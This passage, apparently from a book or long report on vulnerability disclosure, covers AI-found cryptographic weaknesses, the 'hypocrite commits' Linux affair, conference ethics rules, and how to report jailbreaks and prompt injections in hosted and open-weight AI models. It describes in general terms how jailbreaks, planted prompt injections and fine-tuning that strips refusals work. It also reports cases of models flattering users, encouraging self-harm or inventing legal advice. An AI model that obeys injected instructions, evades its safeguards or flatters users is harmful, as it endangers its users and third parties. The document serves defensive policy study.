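Anthropic also published results that November on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new post-quantum encryption standards, which are meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company showed the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it. The main attack was theoretical and needed a quantum computer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

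Some people suspected that AI companies were holding back more dangerous results. On 28 November, Cook (2026) discussed this speculation in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* and gave a reason to doubt it. Four days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once.

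The agencies did not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed a new and valid discovery on 3 December. He would not identify the algorithms either, or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

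On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Constantin's (2026) article the next day, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, gave no further technical details.

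This is close to the model's warning without details. It works unusually well here because users can escape the weakness without understanding it, as long as the new standards are sound. Whitehouse said that about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and that people with reputable services and automatic updates would get it without doing anything. So *a* is high for web browsing, but much lower for equipment that checks its own software with a built-in algorithm, which the NSA says may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The NSA tells operators to plan for replacing such hardware where necessary.

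For messages that an adversary has already recorded, *a* is zero. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read later, and switching later cannot protect what they already have. This is a reason to switch quickly, so that they collect less, and to keep the method secret for as long as the old messages matter.

The warning also confused many readers because it came two days after the lattice papers, and they could not tell whether it referred to them. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, quotes experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. An organisation with a limited budget can't tell which of its old algorithms to replace first. In its guidance, the NSA lists several to remove, but Matishak and Martin point out that the agency doesn't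 say any of them is broken, and that it accepts larger RSA keys, a long-established method, as a stopgap.

It is also unclear how long the secret can last. Two companies found the weaknesses within months of each other, and any other laboratory with a comparable model now knows there are weaknesses to find. The companies point out that not all such laboratories are American.

### Whom the silence protects

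One objection to withholding details is that it protects the seller more than the user. Schneier accused NXP of using secrecy to hide an embarrassing design. Intel launched new desktop processors in October 2017, four months after Horn's report, and its customers had no way of knowing about the flaws. Intel's chief executive sold a large block of shares that November, though the company said the sale was unrelated.

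Under the model, the objection seems right about future buyers. A warning saves them from a bad purchase and loses the seller a sale, so their interests are directly opposed. But a current customer who can't protect themselves, such as a hotel guest whose room key can be forged, gains nothing from publication of the forging method, even if the lock's maker also benefits from silence. The objection is therefore strongest when a seller keeps the details secret and keeps selling the product without a warning.

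A finder can often warn buyers early by naming the affected products while withholding the method. The Saflok researchers did this in 2024, but only after 18 months in which hotels could have bought more of the locks without knowing about the flaw. The Megamos researchers could have done something similar. According to the judgment, Volkswagen was willing to accept a paper without the algorithm, but the researchers thought readers needed it to check their work.

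In the December case, the finders don't sell the flawed algorithms, so they have no sales to protect. But Anthropic and OpenAI know which algorithms are weak, and they have moved their own migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC still gives British organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. The gap between these dates may reflect how hard migration is for a hospital or a bank, but outsiders can't check whether it also reflects what the companies know.

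The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems. A weakness in widely used cryptography could help it read the messages of anyone still using the old methods. No public evidence shows that this influenced the decision to withhold the details, and the agency's advice to switch would reduce the opportunity if people abroad followed it. But neither the agencies nor the companies have named a date for publishing the method. If they wait for US government agencies to finish migrating, they might not publish it until 2035, the current deadline for that migration.

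## Ethics review and disclosure rules at academic security conferences

A judge delayed the Megamos paper. Most academic papers about security flaws never reach a court, but they do have to get past reviewers. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and the four most prestigious in security are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS. A paper at one of them can help make a researcher's career, so their volunteer reviewers can demand things that no law requires, such as telling the vendor about a flaw.

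### Why university ethics boards stayed out

American universities have ethics boards that must approve government-funded research on people. The rules followed medical scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. If Ines were a doctoral student, her board would probably have nothing to review, because she would only be sending a long file name to a copy of Larkmail on her own machine. Her work would involve no human subjects, although its results could harm forty thousand organisations. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) write in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* that boards often lack the expertise to judge technical work, and that many researchers in industry or outside the United States have no board to ask.

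In 2009 people who studied botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, were arguing about whether they could infiltrate one. According to Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, this debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012, which adapts the principles of American medical research ethics to computing. It has four principles:

- Respect for persons means getting informed consent and protecting vulnerable people.
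- Beneficence means weighing likely harms against benefits and reducing the harms.
- Justice means sharing the burdens of research fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest includes complying with the law.

Ines can't ask forty thousand administrators for their consent, so beneficence is the principle most relevant to disclosure. It gives her a reason to tell the company first but doesn't specify how long to wait before publishing. Researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues found the Menlo Report hard to act on, and none of the four conferences mentioned it in a call for papers until 2022. The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without replacing it.

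### The "hypocrite commits" affair

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, tried to show that someone could slip a vulnerability into Linux by disguising it as a repair. Wu and Lu (2020) explain in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they used a tool to find three places in the kernel where one more condition would create a vulnerability. They then wrote three fixes, each under five lines long, that would repair real but minor bugs while also adding the missing condition. They called these fixes "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a project's code).

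That August they emailed the fixes to Linux maintainers under false names. By their account, whenever a maintainer replied that a fix looked good, they immediately pointed out the new bug and sent a correct version. They conceded that this had wasted the maintainers' time.

Four reviewers at IEEE S&P gave the resulting paper scores that put it in the top 5 per cent of submissions. One briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody pursued it, as IEEE S&P (2021) later acknowledged. When the authors tweeted their abstract in November, people objected that the study was an experiment on the maintainers. Linderud and Torres-Arias urged the symposium to reconsider, warning that automated systems might copy a bad change into other versions of Linux without also copying its correction. The chairs sent the authors to their university's ethics board, which decided that the study was not human-subjects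 research, and the symposium kept the paper.

In April 2021 an unrelated project by the same group revived the dispute. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable versions, banned the whole university from contributing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. He also called for a review of everything its members had submitted. Sharma, in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, reports that the developers checked over 150 patches and that Kroah-Hartman reverted 37. The Linux Foundation's advisory board found that no deliberately buggy code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The board recommended that the university review its own patches before sending them and planned to work with researchers on a guide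 to good practice, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers said they hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been looking for the bad patches. Warning people does undermine a test of whether they notice an attack, but a few of the project's leaders could have approved the test without alerting everyone who reviewed patches. Wu and Lu (2021) accepted that they should have consulted the leaders first, and withdrew the paper on 26 April.

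The symposium had been about to vote on retracting the paper. Its investigators concluded that the authors had given the ethics board too little detail and could have learned as much from a simulated project, with far less risk. They also found the experiment weaker than the paper implied. Of five patches sent from two anonymous addresses, one was included by accident and another turned out to be a valid fix, which the developers accepted. The developers rejected the three buggy patches, though not necessarily because of the bugs. The affair therefore took up dozens of developers' time and produced little evidence that the attack works.

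For 2022, IEEE S&P set up an ethics committee and gave reviewers a box to tick if a paper raised ethical concerns. A university board's approval no longer exempted a paper from this review. The symposium noted that such boards may know nothing about responsible disclosure, so its reviewers would have to judge disclosure themselves.

USENIX Security formed a similar committee that year. One senior researcher told Hantke and colleagues that the affair was only a catalyst. USENIX Security had first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, and conferences were growing too large for informal review. The organisers had once discussed every submission in one room, but submissions have more than doubled since 2020.

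### The current rules

The table compares the latest calls for papers from USENIX, IEEE S&P and NDSS, all for 2027, with ACM CCS's call for 2026.

| Conference | Ethics statement | Telling the vendor | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Encouraged | No date set | Ethical problems with the research or its implications |
| IEEE S&P | Required, but may be "None" | By the deadline for answering reviewers | Not telling the vendor; serious ethical or legal concerns |
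| ACM CCS | Required if the paper raises ethical concerns, as work on real vulnerabilities does | No date set; authors should describe steps such as responsible disclosure | Omitting a required statement |
| NDSS | Optional | For high-impact flaws, authors should at least discuss their plan | Too little evidence that the authors dealt with ethical and legal concerns |

IEEE S&P has the strictest rules on notifying vendors of vulnerabilities. It strongly recommends that authors do so before submission, and those who haven't must explain why and describe their plan for disclosure. They must notify vendors by the rebuttal, when authors answer the reviewers' criticisms, unless the chairs allow more time in exceptional cases. The *Call for Papers* for ACNS, a smaller conference, adapts the same policy.

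At USENIX Security and NDSS, the rebuttal comes ten or eleven weeks after submission. If IEEE S&P follows a similar timetable, an author there could wait more than two months to tell the vendor about a flaw that several reviewers already know about. None of the four calls for papers sets a minimum time between telling the vendor and publishing. USENIX will publish papers from its first round of submissions after 14 January 2027, but authors can ask for an embargo until the symposium opens on 11 August.

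USENIX has changed its rules every year. In 2025 it required papers to discuss ethics, and Hantke and colleagues report that it rejected more than 20 per cent of submissions in the first round, mainly because they lacked ethics sections. For 2026, according to USENIX, authors had to attest that they had read the guidelines and believed their research was ethical. They also had to add a page analysing everyone the work might affect, as *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) describes. Ines would have listed Larkmail's maker, its customers and the people who write to them, then considered how publication might hurt each group, what she could do about it and whether to go ahead. The page is optional again for 2027, although ACM CCS had by then adopted USENIX's 2026 policy.

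### When the evidence is an exploit

Supporters of full disclosure have long argued that other researchers need the details of a flaw to check it. Conferences now apply this argument to research in general. Since 2025, USENIX has required authors to publish their results, including artifacts (the code, data and other material behind a paper), or explain why they can't. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who didn't comply faced immediate rejection, even after acceptance. The hypocrite commits paper shows why reviewers want artifacts. Nobody had to examine its patches before it was accepted, and the patches later contradicted some of its claims.

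But if Ines wrote a paper about Larkmail, one of her artifacts would be an exploit. Publishing it before most customers had installed the patch would defeat the purpose of telling the company first. USENIX therefore lets authors show artifacts to reviewers in confidence and state which ones will stay private because of licences, the risk of attacks or harm to the people studied. ACM CCS lists responsible disclosure as an acceptable reason for withholding an artifact, and encourages authors to supply a partial or redacted version. If reviewers aren't convinced by the explanation and can't judge a central claim without the missing code, they may reject the paper. IEEE S&P and NDSS encourage authors to share artifacts but don't require it, so authors there need an exception less.

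Sharing an exploit with reviewers also risks a leak. Authors submitting to USENIX in August 2026 had to post their artifacts at anonymous links by 28 August and keep them available until 15 December. An exploit for an unpatched flaw could therefore sit online for 109 days, protected by reviewers' discretion and an unpublicised address. ACM CCS forbids reviewers from entering any part of a submission into a public AI service, which might store it. Neither conference's call sets a date by which authors must release a withheld exploit, so an exception meant to last until customers have patched could become permanent.

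### How many papers mention disclosure

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, when none of them yet required an ethics section. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers (73 per cent). They found 257 (22 per cent) that mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, and most of these still used the term "responsible disclosure". Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics.

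The 22 per cent is not a compliance rate, because most of the 839 papers offered theory, proofs, better designs or ways to detect flaws, and had no specific vulnerability to disclose. A fair rate would count only papers that reported a flaw in somebody's product. The study recorded what authors wrote, so it can't show whether vendors received a usable report or how long they had before publication.

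Hantke and colleagues searched the four conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for words connected with ethics. These words were rare until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3 per cent of papers, ranging from 16.5 per cent at ACM CCS to 28.3 per cent at USENIX Security. The growth may partly reflect an increase in papers about people, because researchers who study people were already used to ethics review.

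### Reviewers as regulators

Ethics reviewers are unelected, and their discussions are confidential. Junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they knew little about how ethics committees worked. The committees can only recommend rejection, and the program chairs decide, but authors see little difference. Publishing anonymised decisions would help authors learn what the committees consider acceptable. IEEE S&P already publishes a short summary of the reviewers' reasons and concerns with each accepted paper, but these summaries don't cover rejected papers.

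Most of the 20 researchers in that study still wanted conferences to be able to reject unethical work, because authors who didn't care about ethics would otherwise have no reason to change. USENIX, IEEE S&P and NDSS all let authors post their papers online during review, so rejection mainly denies them credit and does not keep a flaw secret. A conference can also accept a paper and attach a warning, as USENIX did in 2023 when experiments raised significant ethical concerns. Copies posted elsewhere may lack the warning, and other researchers may conclude that good enough results excuse bad conduct.

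Enforcement is uneven. One researcher had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another. Ethics committees usually see only papers that reviewers flag, and reviewers focused on technical details may miss problems. One interviewee suggested checking papers at random. Others complained that the rules change every year, and two junior researchers admitted to copying ethics sections from other papers or having an AI model write them. Hantke and colleagues propose shared rules for all four conferences and mandatory ethics sections with clear exceptions.

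Conference review also comes after the research is finished, too late to protect people like the Linux maintainers. The late timing matters less for disclosure, because an author who forgot to notify the vendor can still do so before the paper appears. Several researchers wanted advice at the planning stage, but a service that offered it closed for lack of interest. University boards review research plans earlier, though one researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that board review commonly takes three months.

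IEEE S&P requires authors to disclose a flaw to the vendor but not to get a reply, so an unresponsive vendor can't block a paper. Finding someone to notify can be harder. One researcher described not knowing which open-source library contained a flaw, let alone who maintained it. Other researchers wanted to be able to depart from the usual procedure when a vendor had broken an earlier embargo or needed years to change its hardware. The chairs can allow this, but only at their discretion, which critics already find too opaque.

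### Papers that attack AI models

ACM CCS has special rules for papers on machine learning security. Authors must normally describe who would carry out an attack, which parts of the system it would target, how practical it is and whether it works on more than one kind of model. Reviewers treat a collection of examples found by trial and error as out of scope. These rules help reviewers judge whether an attack matters, but they don't specify whom to tell about it.

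IEEE S&P's disclosure rule covers any vulnerability in a deployed system, which would include an AI model in public use. The conference also requires authors to discuss how others could misuse a new attack. ACM CCS prefers attacks that work on many models. A researcher who finds one may have to notify a dozen developers, each with its own way of receiving reports, or none.

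## Reporting flaws in AI models that are hosted and models that are downloaded

Coordinated disclosure can work with a dozen vendors, though Spectre and Meltdown strained it. It works less well for products that nobody knows how to repair. The practice developed around programs like Larkmail and rests on five assumptions: one vendor is responsible, other people can reproduce the flaw, a patch removes it, the patch reaches users, and the flawed version gradually falls out of use. All five can fail for a language model. Which ones fail depends largely on whether people use the model through its developer's servers (a hosted model) or download its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it themselves (an open-weight model).

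Some flaws in AI products are ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, which vendors can patch as usual. Flaws in the model's own behaviour are harder to deal with. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them when it reads that text for someone else. Prompt injection mostly harms the person using the model, who therefore wants a fix. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the victims may never have used the model.

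### Who is responsible, and whether they can reproduce the flaw

Ordinary programs that share a flaw usually share the faulty code, so the code's maintainer can write one patch for all of them. AI models can share a weakness without sharing code, in which case each developer needs its own fix. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) warned of two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attacks developed on open-weight models also worked on other models, including some unrelated ones. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls such jailbreaks coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs.

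However, a finder can't assume that a jailbreak will transfer from one model to another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared small models from separate training runs on the same data, and found that a jailbreak that worked on one might not work on another. So the finder has to test every model before knowing whom to tell.

Some open-weight models have no obvious vendor. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that people modify these models and publish the results, often in several stages and in different countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for the final version. Even established companies can be hard to reach. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that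 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Reproducing the flaw is harder too. One crash was enough to prove the Larkmail flaw, but a language model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, and its developer expects some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) compares this to a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is nearly useless but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. To show that a model has a general flaw of this sort, a finder needs many examples and some assurance that they weren't picked to make the model look bad.

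Hosted models also change without users seeing a new version number. Once the developer has altered the model, outsiders cannot repeat the original test or tell whether the developer fixed the flaw deliberately or another change happened to remove it. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays the same, so anyone can repeat the test on it years later.

### What a fix can do in a hosted model

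A company that hosts its own model has several ways to respond to a report.

| Response | What it does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks suspicious requests or answers | The model's behaviour, if a reworded request gets past the filter |
| Monitoring | Detects misuse so that the company can close accounts | Harm done before anyone notices |
| Further training | Makes the model refuse more often | The weakness, in a less visible form |
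| Retraining from scratch | Replaces the model, at great expense | Unsafe answers of kinds nobody has tested |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model out of service or restores an earlier version | Whatever flaws the earlier version had |

Fixes to a hosted model take effect for everyone at once, because every request passes through the company's computers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version without users having to install anything. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. By contrast, Larkmail's patch took weeks to write and months to reach many customers.

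CAISI's attack combined conventional software flaws with hijacking of the AI agent, so OpenAI could stop it by blocking any one step. A weakness in the model itself is harder to remove. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. The underlying weakness may still remain. Larkmail's two new lines reject every overlong file name, including ones Ines never tried. Nobody has an equivalent check for harmful requests, which people can word in endless ways, so a company may block the reported wording and leave many others open.

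Zingg and colleagues explain that engineers can't simply correct the faulty part of a model because nobody can reliably trace its behaviour to particular weights, as programmers can trace a crash to a line of code. Light retraining often fails to remove a vulnerability and sometimes makes it harder to detect. Zingg and colleagues think that only retraining from scratch gives certainty that a known vulnerability is gone, and that even a model trained on safe data can produce unsafe answers.

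Test results fit this account. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prompt injections have succeeded less often against newer models but still work at a relatively high rate when attackers get ten attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute found that safeguards had improved but that it could still bypass them in every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

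Developers have also been slow to act on what researchers told them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that the weaknesses described in many papers had mostly persisted. A rare exception was an attack that made ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data. The researchers told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days, and OpenAI made the attack less likely to work only after they published. Publication seems to have pushed the vendor to act, as Bugtraq's members would have predicted. OpenAI also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks, which probably doesn't deter criminals but could put an honest tester in breach of contract.

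### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. The company can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone install it. Open-weight models have no established equivalent of the app stores and automatic updates that deliver software fixes. Some copies run offline, so their owners may never hear of a fix. Owners have trained other copies further, and a fix for the original might not work on those copies or might undo the owners' changes.

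Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can remove a model, which deters casual users, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these sites as where oversight happens in practice, but adds that a model's restrictions on use don't reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified version.

People who run their own copies can also remove the safeguards. They can switch off separate filters and use further training to undo the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of models altered in this way. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that request limits, access controls and monitoring stop working when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

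A determined attacker who can stop an open-weight model from refusing altogether has little need for a jailbreak, so a published report of one does little to help him misuse that model. Publishing the report is more dangerous for hosted models with the same weakness, because he can't remove their safeguards.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that hosted models have this problem too, because many companies let customers train them further. Researchers had removed safeguards this way from both the open-weight Llama 2 and the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a hosting company can inspect the customer's training data, watch how the altered model behaves or stop offering the service, none of which a developer can do once it has released a model's weights.

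### Why the open-source argument fits badly

Supporters of open models often argue, as supporters of open-source software do, that many readers will find the flaws and somebody will fix them. Zingg and colleagues think the comparison with software fails even for models whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Outsiders can rebuild an open-source program and check that it matches the published code. Retraining a large model costs too much for most people, and the result wouldn't match anyway because training involves chance. Outsiders also can't read billions of weights as they would a program, and they may not be able to fix the flaws they find.

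The comparison is weakest for jailbreaks. Each Larkmail administrator who installs the patch leaves attackers with one fewer target, but law-abiding users who update an AI model do not reduce the number of targets, because a criminal can keep the old version and use it against other people. The criminal has no reason to install an update that makes the model less helpful to them.

Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that much of what researchers know about attacks on hosted models came from studying open ones, but conclude that, with current tools, openness favours the attacker. Their conclusion seems right for jailbreaks but less so for prompt injection. A company whose AI assistant reads customers' emails doesn't want strangers giving the assistant orders, so it will want to know about the flaw and install a fix.

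An attacker who already has a copy of a model good enough for the job can keep using it indefinitely, because the copy won't wear out as an iPhone with a flawed chip eventually does. Attackers who want the most capable model available will eventually move to a newer one, which may have better safeguards.

### What happens to a 90-day embargo

Suppose that on 1 March Ines finds a jailbreak that makes five models give dangerous instructions. She tells every developer she can identify that she will publish on 30 May, 90 days later.

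| Model | Situation on 30 May | Likely effect of publishing the method |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, quick developer | A filter has blocked her examples since 4 March | Attackers look for variations that the filter misses |
| Hosted, slow developer | No change | Attackers can use the method until publicity forces a response |
| Open-weight, active developer | A better version came out on 20 May | Attackers can keep using the old version |
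| Open-weight, developer refuses to act | No change | Attackers learn a method that nobody will block |
| Modified copy, maintainer unknown | Nobody has received her report | Attackers learn a method that nobody will block |

The deadline may still push the slow hosting company to act, since it could have added a filter within days. The old open-weight copies, however, will be as vulnerable on day 900 as on day 90. Ines would never publish if she waited until every model was safe, but publishing everything would expose people to attacks that no developer can stop with an update.

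She could base the date on the hosted models alone, since their developers can respond. Even then, 90 days may be far more time than developers need to add a filter, and too little to retrain a model. She could also publish the result on 30 May but withhold the prompts that worked, since most people who might be hurt by a jailbreak can't protect themselves by reading the prompts.

Some researchers publish without an embargo. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but its author notified none of the companies because the general techniques were already widely known. An embargo would have protected little, but the companies could still have used the author's examples to test their safeguards. The author offered these examples to researchers on request.

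### Reporting flaws without a patch in mind

Cattell and colleagues proposed a different process, called coordinated flaw disclosure, in 2024. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, so it needn't involve an attacker. The process depends on the model card, a document in which the developer states the model's purpose and known limits. A finder submits examples and explains how they contradict the card. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data from the developer. Software would check that accepted flaws were real and test later versions to see whether the flaws had returned.

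Comparing a model with the public promises in its model card suits a product that makes mistakes by design. But a developer can reduce the number of reportable flaws by promising less. If the card says the model has no protection against prompt injection, prompt injection is out of scope. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by extending the card to cover uses that become common, even if the developer did not intend them.

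*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day trial of the scheme at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. In the trial, 495 people produced 200 reports on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most reports failed the first check, often because they showed one instance of a known problem rather than a systematic flaw. The organisers introduced prizes of $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for systematic ones, then stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. They paid $7,400 in total.

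The remedy was often to change the documentation. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the organisers changed the model card to say that OLMo was not suitable for giving such advice. That helps a responsible company choose a model, but it doesn't stop OLMo from giving the advice. The trial also didn't test the independent panel, because representatives of the model's own safety programme judged the reports. McGregor and colleagues said that what to disclose and when remained an open question.

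### Protection for testers

Researchers can test an open-weight model on their own computers, but testing a hosted one carries the same legal risks as testing a hosted Larkmail. In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for independent testing, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues renewed the call in 2025 and asked for better ways for outsiders to report flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a shared reporting centre might work. Developers and agencies would subscribe to the subjects that concerned them, so Meta could receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

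OpenAI and Anthropic have opened bug bounties for ways around their safeguards, with support from Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

### One report for many developers

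In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to build part of the missing system. They first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems let finders stay anonymous. The group found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so a finder who wanted to notify them all had to fill in a separate form for each.

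FLARE-AI is a single form that produces a machine-readable report. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The finder first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for a researcher covered by a company's safe harbour, so the form doesn't accept reports involving it and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Finders of other flaws can download the report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

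The developers of FLARE-AI consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws they had found. By the time of the paper, the system was a public demonstration, and several organisations had committed to connecting to it. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether it produced more reports or faster fixes. Sending a report to everyone solves the problem of finding the vendors, but each additional recipient could leak it, and the form doesn't settle when the finder should publish.

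### Publishing the result and keeping the attack

Researchers have begun to release their findings in a public and a restricted version. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) published his methods, scoring rules and edited prompts, but showed the full transcripts only to the affected companies and, in confidence, to peer reviewers. He also offered them a cryptographic fingerprint of the private files, so an auditor could confirm that they had all received the same data.

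*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends withholding the exact prompts even from developers, who should be told only what kind of failure occurred and which protection it defeated. Approved auditors would have access to the evidence. Developers who had the prompts might train their models to pass the test without making them safer in general. Withholding the prompts makes sense for a benchmark that will be reused, but a developer trying to reproduce a flaw needs a prompt that triggers it. A finder could give the developer half of the working prompts and keep the rest to check the fix.

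These arrangements resemble what Culp wanted in 2001, when he asked finders to describe flaws without supplying exploits. Withholding details may work better for AI than it did for Windows. A software patch reveals the flaw it fixes, but a hosting company's fix stays on its servers, and comparing two sets of weights reveals much less than comparing two versions of a program. However, Zingg and colleagues say that finding a weakness in a language model mostly takes enough spending on computing, so a determined attacker may not need the withheld prompts. The old complaint about insiders also applies, because each author decides who is trustworthy enough to see the evidence.

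### Reducing harm when the model stays flawed

Reports can still help companies that build products on AI models, because those companies want their products to work as intended. They can avoid a use that the developer has ruled out, choose another model or add their own filters. Anyone running an open-weight model can disable a filter, but that doesn't matter to a company, such as a bank, that wants to keep it on.

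They can also restrict what the model can do. If an assistant can read email but can't send any without its user's approval, a planted instruction does less damage. Schwarz recommends that systems track where each piece of text came from and check again before the model's output triggers an action. At DEF CON, the organisers discovered that they had connected OLMo's safety filter too permissively. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. A programmer can correct that kind of mistake, and the usual rules of disclosure apply to it.

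Measures outside the AI system may best protect people who never chose to use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of companies that make DNA to order and screen requests for dangerous sequences. Screening works just as well if the customer used an old model with its safeguards removed.

Reports can also improve the next model. Better refusal training should help hosted models, but it helps open-weight models less because users can undo it. Developers of open-weight models may achieve more by removing dangerous material from the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as protections added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. Casper and colleagues describe good results for knowledge about biological weapons, but one attempt on gpt-oss failed.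 It is also unclear whether the method can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Developers can't filter the training data of a model they have already trained, so a report of this kind is most useful if it arrives before the next training run begins.

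## Whether releasing an AI model should follow the rules for disclosing a flaw

A developer that releases an AI model is publishing a capability, and the weaknesses people might exploit with it are elsewhere, such as in mail servers, bank procedures or the human immune system. This differs from a jailbreak report, which describes a flaw in the model itself. Even so, AI companies and their critics have since 2019 borrowed the language of software disclosure to argue about releases.

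### GPT-2 as "responsible disclosure"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausibly human text, but held back the weights of its larger versions. The company worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages, and Shevlane and Dafoe quote its description of this policy as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The largest version came out 264 days after the announcement, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

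Releasing GPT-2 was only loosely comparable to disclosing a software flaw. An embargo gives a vendor time to write a patch. GPT-2 could be used to exploit readers' habit of assuming that a person wrote what they are reading, and no vendor could fix that during the nine months of the model's staged release.

OpenAI's critics also borrowed from software security, but they used the arguments for full disclosure. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code. The team argued that malicious people could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that security through obscurity doesn't work. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were harmless. When his own team published one, he said the danger of such models was a reason for openness,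 as in security research. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt GPT-2 and released their copy to show that holding it back was futile. Gokaslan also pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month.

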